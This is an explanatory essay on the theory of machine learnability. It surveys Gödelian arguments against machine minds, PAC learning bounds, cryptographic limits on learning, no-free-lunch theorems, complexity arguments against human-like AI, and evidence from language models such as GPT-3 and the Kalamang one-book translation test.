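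Penrose replied that the contradiction goes away if the reasoner may assert only P-sentences. He described an imaginary system that asserts exactly the true P-sentences and can safely trust itself. The example works, but the system is uncomputable by definition. The example therefore shows that something other than a computer could be certain of its own soundness, but it doesn't show whether people have that certainty.

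Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas and Penrose would have to rule out the second possibility. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view.

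Even if the argument succeeded, it would hardly affect the claim about skills. Lucas allowed that we could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it. In his argument, each machine is defeated by a question about its own Gödel sentence. He called that question niggling and even trivial, and no job requires a person to answer it.

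### Programs that revise their answers

Lucas and Penrose mostly consider what a mathematician can assert once and for all, but mathematicians change their minds. They accepted Alfred Kempe's attempted proof of the four-colour theorem for some years before anyone found the mistake, and one of its ideas still became an important part of the successful 1976 proof.

The trial-and-error procedures that Putnam studied in 1965, which eventually settle on an answer, are a simple model of this. A procedure can decide whether exactly one of two programs stops with at most two changes of answer. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" when one program stops, and switches back if the other does. To decide whether an even number of programs on a list will stop, it may need as many changes as there are programs, so no fixed limit works for every list. Putnam proved that trial and error can settle exactly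 those questions that an ordinary program could answer if it also had correct answers to the halting problem. Gold's *Limiting recursion*, in the same issue of the journal, treated problems of the same sort.

A mind that revises its guesses can therefore do more than any program that must stop and give a final answer, but so can a program that revises its guesses. One such program applies the limit procedure for the halting problem to every P-sentence, accepting each sentence unless the computation it describes stops. The sentences it never rejects are exactly the true ones, including G(F) for every consistent F.

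Lucas had discussed a similar machine, proposed by the logician Hartley Rogers, which would provisionally adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture and drop any that led to a contradiction. He answered that the machine would still follow rules and so have a Gödel sentence. However, he wrote in a footnote that the theorem applies if a program can list the added sentences, and no program can list the P-sentences that survive every revision.

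This program has no mathematical insight. It accepts Goldbach's conjecture only because no counterexample has turned up yet. But it shows that a computer can eventually be right about each Gödel sentence. Lucas and Penrose need people to be *certain* of these sentences, which brings back the problem of how people know that they are consistent. No trial-and-error procedure can settle, for every program, whether it stops on every possible input, but nobody has shown that people can do this either.

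### The mathematical proofs of 2026

The idea that mathematical insight is beyond machines also drew support from experience, since computers in the 1990s could calculate and check but did very little original mathematics. Feferman wrote that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by mechanically generating every proof until the right one appears. He thought machines could not share the understanding involved.

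That evidence no longer exists. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. It found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

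These results are more awkward for Penrose than for Lucas. Lucas expected machines might do better than people in nearly all respects. Penrose thought sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal a computer's lack of understanding, and he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could even converse as fluently as the robot mathematician in his book. He could still say that today's systems understand nothing, but it is now much harder to name mathematics they cannot do as a result.

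OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not change the logical argument. The proof has a version for the proof checker Lean, which works within a formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, and no number of theorems proved inside the system can show whether people can see that the sentence is true.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the complexity of the brain instead. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) concludes that AGI, which for them means a machine that emulates human intelligence and acts in the real world, is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument at length. In brief:

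1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict such systems well enough.
4. So AGI is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, averaging over a complex system's behaviour loses information, and the system's next step depends on more than the last one or two. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that even approximate models must fail, because the models' results deviate exponentially from reality.

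Rapaport, a computer scientist, answers that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical difficulty. They write of "known" types of model and "existing" forms of mathematics, which leaves room for new ones. To exclude new ones they need a proof, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg instead. Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

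The first premise is even weaker. An emulation copies the process inside a system, while a simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs. Rapaport thinks AGI needs only a simulation, which can be imperfect as long as it falls within the range of human ability. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to match them.

This also answers the objection about exponential errors, which matter when the goal is to predict what one particular person will do next. A weather model's forecast diverges from the actual weather within weeks, but the model still produces realistic weather. Similarly, a translation program doesn't have to predict what a particular translator would write on a given afternoon, because any good translation will do.

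One of Landgrebe and Smith's supporting claims, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, has also become less plausible. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably already responded appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

### Experiences are not skills

Chalmers separates three questions that debates about minds and machines often treat as one: what it takes to simulate our physical behaviour, to produce conscious awareness, and to explain that awareness. The claim about AI depends only on the first. Other people can judge how well a sommelier identifies grapes, describes wines and recommends one to go with the fish, but what the wine tastes like to the sommelier is not a performance. Someone could believe that no computer will ever taste anything and still expect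 a computer with a good chemical sensor to do the sommelier's job.

Penrose's position does conflict with the claim, because he holds that computation cannot simulate the physical processes that produce awareness, and that the difference would show in behaviour. But his main reason is the Gödel argument.

Whether an ability counts as a skill sometimes depends on how success is defined. Consoling a bereaved friend is a skill if it means finding words and silences that help. But if it means sharing the friend's grief, success depends on what the consoler feels, which no test of performance can settle. For most skills, this distinction between performance and feeling does not arise. A program that composes in the style of Bach, to use Rapaport's example, really does write music, whether or not the music is good.

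### The finite table

Maudlin has a much shorter argument that a program could match anyone's outward behaviour. Penrose could not understand a question that takes 100 millennia to pronounce, so there are only finitely many conversations he could take part in. A table like the one for Portuguese texts could therefore list his reply at every point in each of them.

The same reasoning covers skills that involve more than words, since people live for a limited time and their senses and muscles have limited precision. Suppose ten million bits a second are enough to record everything a person senses, down to the smallest difference that could affect what they do. An 80-year life then takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the number of possible sequences of experience has about 7.6 quadrillion digits. That number is still finite, so a finite table can give the person's response at every point in every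 sequence. If the person sometimes acts at random, the table can hold probabilities, to as many decimal places as we like.

The table has to cover lives the person might have led as well as the one they did. A recording of their actual responses would be far smaller, but it would have none of their skills, because it would go wrong as soon as someone asked a different question.

The table argument works even if the brain depends on uncomputable physics, as Penrose believes. He objected that the same reasoning would let a finite set of observations support any physical theory, which is a good reason not to treat the table as an explanation of the brain. He also objected that the table would be exponentially larger than the person it imitates, and that whoever filled it in would already need to understand the questions. These are good reasons to think that nobody will ever have such a table.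 But computability requires only that the table exist, and none of the objections shows that it doesn't.

For any human skill, therefore, some program matches what people do in every situation they could meet, to any stated precision. As with the Portuguese table, the existence of such a program doesn't settle whether a machine could learn the skill.

The length of the program matters much more. A learner can be guaranteed to make at most L mistakes while learning a program of up to L bits, but that guarantee is useless when L is the size of the table. If computers can simulate the physics of the brain, there is a far shorter program, roughly as long as a description of the brain and its surroundings. If they can't, a skill that a brain performs easily might have no program much shorter than the table. In that case the skill would be computable, but no learner could find the program even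 from a million lifetimes of experience.

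## What can be learned with limited data and time, 1984 to 2025

A learner that tries every program up to some length will eventually find the right one, but that could take longer than the age of the universe. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that excludes such learners. He asked which skills a machine can acquire in a feasible number of steps without anyone explicitly programming them. He considered only yes-or-no skills, such as recognising whether an object is a table. People learn many of these without being able to explain how they do them.

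### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant's learner may end on a rule that is slightly wrong, whereas Gold's learner of 1967 had to end on an exactly correct grammar. Valiant's learner may also occasionally fail altogether because it saw unrepresentative examples. In the modern version of the definition, the learner draws random examples from some source and proposes a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the proposed rule must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of further examples from the same source. The learner must achieve this whichever rule in a given class is the correct one, and for every possible source.

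The learner must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. For a problem of size 1,000, a learner that takes n³ steps needs a billion steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹. The whole standard is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

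The guarantee applies to average performance over many cases. On the Mindscape Podcast, Valiant warned that it ensures very little about any single case, so people should be careful about using such systems where safety is critical. A program that misses one rare disease every time can still have an error rate below 1 per cent. The guarantee also no longer holds if the data come from a different source. A translation program that learned from contracts may meet the standard on new contracts but fail on poems.

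### How many examples are enough

Suppose the right rule is one of a finite set H of candidates, and write |H| for their number. The learner collects m random examples and picks any candidate that fits them all. We can work out how large m has to be:

1. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
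2. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. That chance is at most δ if m is at least (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

If ε = δ = 0.01, the learner must have a 99 per cent chance of finding a rule that is right at least 99 per cent of the time. If 1,000 bits of the skill are unknown, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate rules, and the formula gives 100 × (693.1 + 4.6), or about 70,000 examples. If prior knowledge leaves only 100 bits unknown, about 7,400 examples are enough. A Spanish speaker learning Portuguese has the same kind of head start.

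Learning from so few examples is possible because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Doubling the number of candidates adds just 69 examples, and cutting δ to 0.0001 for extra confidence adds about 460. Reducing ε to 0.001 for greater accuracy takes ten times as many examples. A learner also needs far more examples when it knows little about the skill. If it knows only that the skill has a ten-megabyte program, it needs about 5.5 billion examples to be sure of the same result.

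These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, and they don't include computing time. The learner has to find a candidate that fits all the examples, and searching through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates may be infeasible even when only one fits.

Valiant found three classes of rule for which the computation is feasible as well. In one, each rule is a list of short conditions that must all be met, such as "the applicant has a job or a guarantor, and has no unpaid debts". With 100 yes-or-no features and at most two features in each condition, there are only about 20,000 possible conditions. The learner starts by assuming all of them apply and crosses out any that a successful applicant fails to meet. The remaining conditions form its rule.

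### Rules that are easy to use but infeasible to learn

Valiant suspected, based on evidence from cryptography, that no such method works for every rule that is easy to compute. In 1994, Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* extended this argument to much simpler kinds of rule.

The RSA cryptosystem, which they used, shows how the argument works. Alice publishes two numbers, N and e. Anyone can send her a message x, written as a number, by calculating xᵉ, dividing by N and sending the remainder. Alice recovers x by raising what she receives to a secret power d, dividing by N and taking the remainder. Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 is sent as 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Alice then calculates 31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4.

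An eavesdropper, Eve, can choose messages and encode them with the public numbers, which gives her as many coded messages with known answers as she likes. If a fast learner could learn to decode from these examples, Eve could use it to read Alice's messages.

The task is fair in that a short decoding program exists. If N has 2,048 bits, the program's only unknown is d, which has at most 2,048 bits. The sample bound implies that about 142,000 examples are enough to identify a decoding rule that is right at least 99 per cent of the time, and a laptop could produce them within a minute. Yet no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find d in a realistic time.

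Kearns and Valiant proved that a polynomial-time learner for any of three classes of rules could be used to break RSA encryption. The classes are formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", machines with a limited number of internal states, and a simplified kind of neural network. The result holds however the learner represents its rules, and even if it predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* extended the result to learners that can choose their own examples and ask for the answers. The extension covers the formulas and the neural networks, among other classes.

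These results all depend on the unproven assumption that breaking RSA is hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could do it. The results also apply to whole classes, so some neural networks are easy to learn from examples even if others are not. But if the assumption holds, no learner on an ordinary computer can handle the hard cases in a realistic time, however smart it is.

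As with translation between programming languages, this hardly counts against the claim about human skills, because people cannot learn to decode RSA from examples either. Valiant said on the podcast that people live off the things that are easy to learn and use the hard ones for cryptography, and that we do not understand those in between very well.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Other results seem to rule out general learners. David Wolpert proved the best-known one about learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one about search in 1997.

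The theorem about learning concerns a finite set X of inputs and a finite set Y of answers. The learner sees the right answers for some of the inputs and predicts the rest. If we average over all functions from X to Y with equal weight, every learner gets exactly 1/|Y| of the unseen inputs right. With two possible answers, that is half, the same as random guessing.

Suppose, for example, that mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. A learner that has seen five kinds has three left to predict, and eight functions fit what it has seen. Whatever it predicts, all three predictions are correct for one of those functions, two are correct for three functions, one is correct for three functions, and none are correct for the remaining function. The average across the eight functions is 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

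The theorem about search covers methods that try points in X one at a time, without repeats, and see the value of an unknown function at each. Over all functions from X to Y, every possible list of the first m values comes up equally often, whichever method chose the points. So on average, a method that moves towards high values finds them no sooner than one that moves away from them.

Both theorems depend on the equal weights. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists them beside results on "free lunches" in other settings, including continuous spaces. Even in the finite setting, almost all functions have no pattern. There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, so describing a typical way of sorting them into two groups takes about 10³⁰ bits. If a brain could hold a sorting rule of up to 10¹⁶ bits, a person could carry out fewer than one function in 2 to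 the power of 10²⁹. An average over all functions therefore gives almost no information about performance on the ones people use.

The theorems also apply to people, who learn much better than chance because the problems they face have patterns that their brains are suited to finding. A learner that favours short programs, as Solomonoff's predictor does, also does well on patterned problems. The tradeoff is that it does badly on patternless problems, which nobody needs to solve.

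Hassabis draws a milder conclusion in Hassabis and Manyika's interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), and made a similar point in an exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He says any finite system has to specialise to some degree, because no practical system can be the best at every possible task. But a system that specialised in problems with some pattern could still cover every human skill.

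### Learning by being told

So far the learner has had only examples. People also receive instructions, which can turn an infeasible problem into a trivial one.

Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp. Some of the switches are on a secret list, and the lamp should be on when an odd number of the listed switches are up. Computer scientists call this a parity rule. The learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on for each, and has to work out the list.

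If the lamp is reliable, this is easy. Each observation gives an equation about which switches are on the list, and slightly more than 1,000 observations are enough to solve for all of them. If the lamp shows the wrong state one time in ten, this method fails, because solving the equations means combining hundreds of them, and the errors accumulate.

Fewer than 9,000 observations are still enough to identify the right list with 99 per cent confidence, because that list predicts the lamp correctly 90 per cent of the time and any wrong list only 50 per cent. But the learner can't find it by gradually improving a guess, because a list with one mistake predicts no better than a list with 500. Trying every list would mean testing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and the faster methods computer scientists have developed would still take far too long.

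A person who knows the list can pass it on in about two lines of text, and the learner then only has to count switches.

Experiments can help too. If the learner can set the switches, it can put one up and the rest down, then see whether the lamp comes on. If the fault occurs independently on each try, 20 tries per switch are enough to identify the whole list with more than 99 per cent confidence. This does not work for every hard rule, because Angluin's result covers learners that choose their own examples.

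In 1984 Valiant treated being told a rule as a form of programming rather than learning, although he saw that teaching often combines the two. If only simple concepts can be learned from examples, he wrote, a good teacher has to identify, name and order the intermediate concepts, much as a programmer would. The student then learns each step from examples, even though they could not have learned the complete skill that way all at once.

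Valiant later made instruction part of a broader ability he calls educability, which he describes in his 2024 book *The Importance of Being Educable*. On the podcast he said it has three parts: learning from experience, chaining things learned in different contexts, and taking in a theory that someone else states. A dog that learns a trick from rewards is using the first, and a student who applies a theory of physics a minute after hearing it in a lecture is using the third. Valiant accepts that other animals have some of these abilities, and suggests that the combination made human civilisation possible.

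He also thinks educability should be measurable. A one-hour test would cover only what the person learned during that hour, so its subject matter would have to be obscure enough that nobody already knew it. Educability is close to what "sufficiently smart" has to mean in the claim about AI, because it is about how well a learner gains new skills rather than how many it already has.

Instruction works only if someone knows the rule and can put it into words, and the learner knows enough to understand it. No one can state a complete rule for recognising tables or judging when a customer is about to lose their temper, so learners still depend mainly on examples and practice for such skills.

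### The argument that human-like AI is intractable

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can sample perfect examples of situations paired with things people might do in them, and she can use any present or future learning method.

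The target is also very low. Her program must fit within a given length and respond as a human might slightly more often than chance. She needs only a small probability of producing such a program, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that one exists.

They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and prove that it is intractable by comparing it with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we can sample strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. We know that either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which.
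2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. In technical terms it is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.
3. Suppose some fast method solves AI-by-Learning. We can run it on the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour, and then test the resulting program on new strings.
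4. If the program beats chance, some short program predicts the labels perfectly. If repeated runs never beat chance, almost certainly none does. We have then solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the time and data needed become astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that differs greatly from a human mind. They say the same of single capacities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

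Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 3. The proof needs a method that works for every source of data that a computer can sample quickly, but a method that learns human behaviour only has to work on data about human behaviour. That data has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Nothing guarantees that the method would also work on Hirahara's strings.

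Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising pictures in the well-known ImageNet collection, and even to telling bright pictures from dark ones. Neural networks learned to recognise ImageNet pictures in 2012, partly because their design suited natural images. Computer scientists call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and it is a form of prior knowledge.

This objection defeats the proof as it stands. Dr Ingenia's perfect data make her problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every possible source makes it far harder. The theorem therefore does not give a minimum difficulty for the real problem. The only conclusion left is that some easily computed rules are infeasible to learn, which Valiant had already suspected in 1984.

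One could repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, including those that nobody can learn from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, the algorithm may become much easier to learn. For example, Eve could learn to decode RSA very quickly if she could see Alice's working. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable, but he thinks any proof that it isn't would have to describe the structure of that behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done.

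Like Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the theorem requires more human-likeness than the claim about skills does. In AI-by-Learning, a response succeeds if a human might give it, whereas an employer wants good responses.

### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis (2024) took almost the opposite view in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. He conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer instead of a quantum one, can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature".

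His main examples are two DeepMind systems. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes to within about the width of an atom in 2020, although a typical protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways. Each system used a large amount of computing in advance to learn a model of its subject, which then narrowed the search to a few plausible options.

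Hassabis gave his reasons in a 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He argued that natural things have been through some process of selection, such as evolution for living things, weathering for mountains or gravity for the orbits of planets. What survives therefore has structure, he said, which a neural network can find by following gradual improvements. He allowed that factoring large numbers may have no pattern to learn, and that chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start have large effects later, may be difficult to model.

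DeepMind chose these impressive examples because they suited its methods. Hassabis says a suitable problem has a huge space of possibilities, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Go has a simulator because a computer can play against itself. AlphaFold started from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and its designers built in physical and evolutionary constraints. Many human skills, such as managing a team, have neither a simulator nor a clear measure of success.

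The conjecture could also be true without supporting the claim about general learners. It requires an efficient algorithm for each pattern, but the algorithms could differ, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold were separate systems. If a few hundred algorithms covered every pattern, one program could run them all and keep whichever did best on new examples, using a few hundred times as much computation. If each skill needed its own algorithm, engineers would have to design one every time, and success at one skill would be little evidence about when the next would follow.

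Human skills probably fall within the conjecture. Hassabis argues in the interview with Manyika that even intuition is knowledge the brain has acquired through experience, so an AI system could eventually model it. A more direct argument is that people learn these skills in less than a lifetime, using a brain of limited size, so at least one efficient learner exists for all of them. Since the same brain can learn to weld, play the violin or read contracts, that learner is fairly general.

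The weak point in the case for a general learner is that the brain may start with knowledge the learner lacks. Alice decodes messages easily because she has a secret number, which Eve cannot work out by watching her. If inborn knowledge were like that number, a machine without it might watch people forever and never learn what a child picks up in a year.

But evolution had to find that knowledge by trial and error, with survival as the feedback, and Valiant treats this as another case of learning from examples. Evolution could hardly have found anything like the secret list of switches, where a nearly correct answer is no better than a random one. Inborn knowledge must mostly be knowledge that was useful even when incomplete, which is the kind a gradual learner can find.

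However, evolution took billions of years, so this argument supports learnability, not speed. Much of what people know also took a long time to discover. Valiant said on the podcast that children learn the meanings of words fairly reliably, but that working out the laws of physics by looking at the stars took great effort. A physics student learns those laws in a few years because other people have written them down. A machine could learn as quickly only if it could start, in some comparable way, from what evolution and earlier generations had found.

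## The argument from language models, 2020 to 2024

Earlier generations wrote down much of what they found out, and a language model starts by learning to predict that writing. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens.

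GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, made this procedure the usual evidence for fast general learning. The argument goes like this:

1. Training on one objective, predicting text, gave the model many skills that nobody had programmed.
2. The trained model can also pick up new tasks from a few examples.
3. Both abilities improved as models grew.
4. So a large enough model with varied enough training will pick up any skill.

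Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported the three premises as results of their experiments with GPT-3. The argument's conclusion is closer to Gwern Branwen's hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the same year, that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale nobody could yet reach. Branwen did not think GPT-3 was enough, and called it only a text predictor. The essay's answer to whether such models are part of AGI is "Not the whole picture, but a big part."

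### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. Researchers had usually prepared a language model for each task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone. They put an instruction in the prompt and added no worked examples, one, or as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

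| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

College applicants averaged 57 per cent on the analogies. When given examples, GPT-3 also got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the sums. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. Nobody had programmed it to add, so these results are good evidence for the first premise.

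Size clearly mattered, since GPT-3 got every two-digit addition problem right while the next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half right. Across 42 tests, examples in the prompt also helped large models more than small ones. But Branwen noticed that although the average error in predicting text fell smoothly as models grew, nobody knew how to predict from that curve which abilities would appear when.

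Models have since far exceeded these scores, and AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on tasks such as solving maths problems or navigating websites. The later successes are therefore better evidence for a broader argument about training than for the original argument about predicting text. The phrase "nobody programmed" also fits them less well, because somebody has to choose and build the practice tasks.

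### How a fixed model picks up a task

Suppose a web page has the lines "cheese = fromage", "bread = pain" and "milk = lait", and the next line begins "apple =". To predict the rest, a model has to work out from the earlier lines that this page gives French translations. Other pages with the same layout give German translations or prices, so no single answer to "apple =" predicts all of them well. Over many such pages, pretraining favours parameters that let the model infer the rule from the earlier lines and apply it to the next one.

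Brown and colleagues describe language models as learning in two loops. The slow outer loop is pretraining, which changes the parameters a little after each batch of text. The fast inner loop, in-context learning, happens while the trained model processes a prompt. The parameters stay fixed, but for each token the model calculates temporary numbers that depend on that token and the ones before it. If the prompt contains twenty words full of stray punctuation, each followed by the clean word, these numbers carry information about the task, and the model can clean up a twenty-first word. The model doesn't retain what it learned from the prompt after the prompt is gone.

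The inner loop can be fast because the outer loop, pretraining, has already ruled out most possible tasks. Suppose pretraining leaves a thousand tasks that a prompt could plausibly specify, and each example rules out half of those that remain. Ten examples are then enough to identify the right one. In the sample bounds, the prior knowledge from pretraining corresponds to a smaller set of candidates.

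Picking one task out of a thousand familiar ones is recognition, which doesn't help with an unfamiliar task. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the prompt or recognises them from training. They took the word puzzles as evidence of real learning, because GPT-3 could rarely do them without examples and such artificial tasks are unlikely to appear in the training text. The improvement with examples is not conclusive, since examples would help with recognition too. The puzzles' artificiality is better evidence, though even these puzzles draw on familiar knowledge of spelling.

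The last row of the table shows that GPT-3 failed to reverse words even with a hundred examples. This is surprising because reversing a word takes a very short program, much shorter than one for solving anagrams, which needs a dictionary. A learner that favoured short programs, as Solomonoff's predictor does, should need very few examples. One likely reason for the failure is that GPT-3's input consists of tokens, which often cover several letters, so it does not receive the spelling directly. How quickly a model learns a task therefore depends on the model's design as well as on how simple the task is.

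Branwen offers a speculative but plausible explanation of why scale and variety help. A network can reduce its error on sums by memorising common ones. Once the data contain enough different sums, memorising them takes more room than a general procedure for adding, and training tends to produce the procedure instead. Similarly, a general method of learning from context eventually works better than memorising each task separately. Branwen cites video-game experiments that fit this account, in which programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each one individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with new ones.

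### Proofs that text predictors can learn anything

Some theorists have tried to prove that predicting the next token is enough to learn any skill. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even a very simple predictor can learn any task that a computer can do efficiently, given the right training text. The predictor only computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each possible token and picks the token with the highest sum.

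The trick is to write out the working. Take the rule "exactly one of these two switches is up", and count up as 1 and down as 0. No weighted sum of the two switches, compared with a fixed threshold, gives the right answer in all four cases. But suppose the training text first records whether both switches are up, again as 1 or 0, and only then gives the answer. The predictor can now add the two switches and subtract twice the recorded number, which is always correct. The general proof extends this idea:

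1. Any program that runs for a limited time corresponds to a network of simple gates, each of which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the running time.
2. The training text lists every gate's result in order, so each token is a simple function of the tokens before it.
3. Functions this simple are efficiently learnable in Valiant's sense. If there are N gates and the predictor's error on each is at most ε/N, the whole chain goes wrong at most a fraction ε of the time.
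4. Given a new input, the trained predictor writes out the intermediate results itself and ends with the answer.

Malach concludes that if some program amounts to AGI, it is theoretically plausible to reach AGI by training a simple next-token predictor on appropriate data. But in the proof, the training text comes from running the program that the predictor is supposed to learn, so whoever produces the text already has the program. This is like telling the learner the secret list in the example of the 1,000 switches and the lamp. Malach acknowledges that data with all the intermediate steps may be hard or even impossible to get.

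Leaving out steps can greatly increase the computing time needed for learning. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its "length complexity" and shows how it trades off against computing time. Suppose the lamp depends on all 1,000 switches. If each intermediate result combines two earlier values, the text needs about 1,000 results, and the learner has roughly half a million pairs to choose from at each step. If each result combines ten values, about 110 results are enough, but there are at least 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. The shorter text makes the problem infeasible for the usual kind of gradual learner.

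A learner can need a great many examples even when it is shown every step. Malach trained a simple network to multiply four-digit numbers, with the full long multiplication written out in the training text. It got 96.9 per cent of new products exactly right, while GPT-4's reported score was 5.3 per cent. But the training ran through 100 million worked examples, drawn from three quarters of all possible pairs of four-digit numbers. A child who knows the times tables needs far fewer. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a skill can be learned, given a demanding assumption about the data, but gives little support to the claim that it can be learned quickly.

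### Translating Kalamang from one book

A language missing from a model's training data is a better test of in-context learning than a word puzzle, because the model can't recognise words that weren't in that data. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built such a test, Machine Translation from One Book, around Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, almost no presence online, and no widely spoken close relative. Sebastian Ruder describes the test in *True Zero-shot MT* (2024).

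The materials resemble what a person might use to learn a second language. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on long prompts that reused the test, lists them as a complete grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. For a human comparison, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the paired sentences and the internet for reference.

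The scores use chrF, which measures, from 0 to 100, the overlap between short runs of characters in a translation and in a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the original scores for translating into Kalamang as 45.8 for a language model and 57.0 for the human. In early 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt could hold the entire book, scored 59.1. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model scored 17.4 with no materials and 58.2 with the grammar and the sentence pairs.

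These scores show that the models were learning something from the prompt. They learned quickly, since a model takes minutes at most to process a book, and they needed very little material.

But Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that matching Tanzer's score was easier than it sounds. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and chrF doesn't account for word order. Tanzer also wasn't fluent, so the model was being compared with another beginner.

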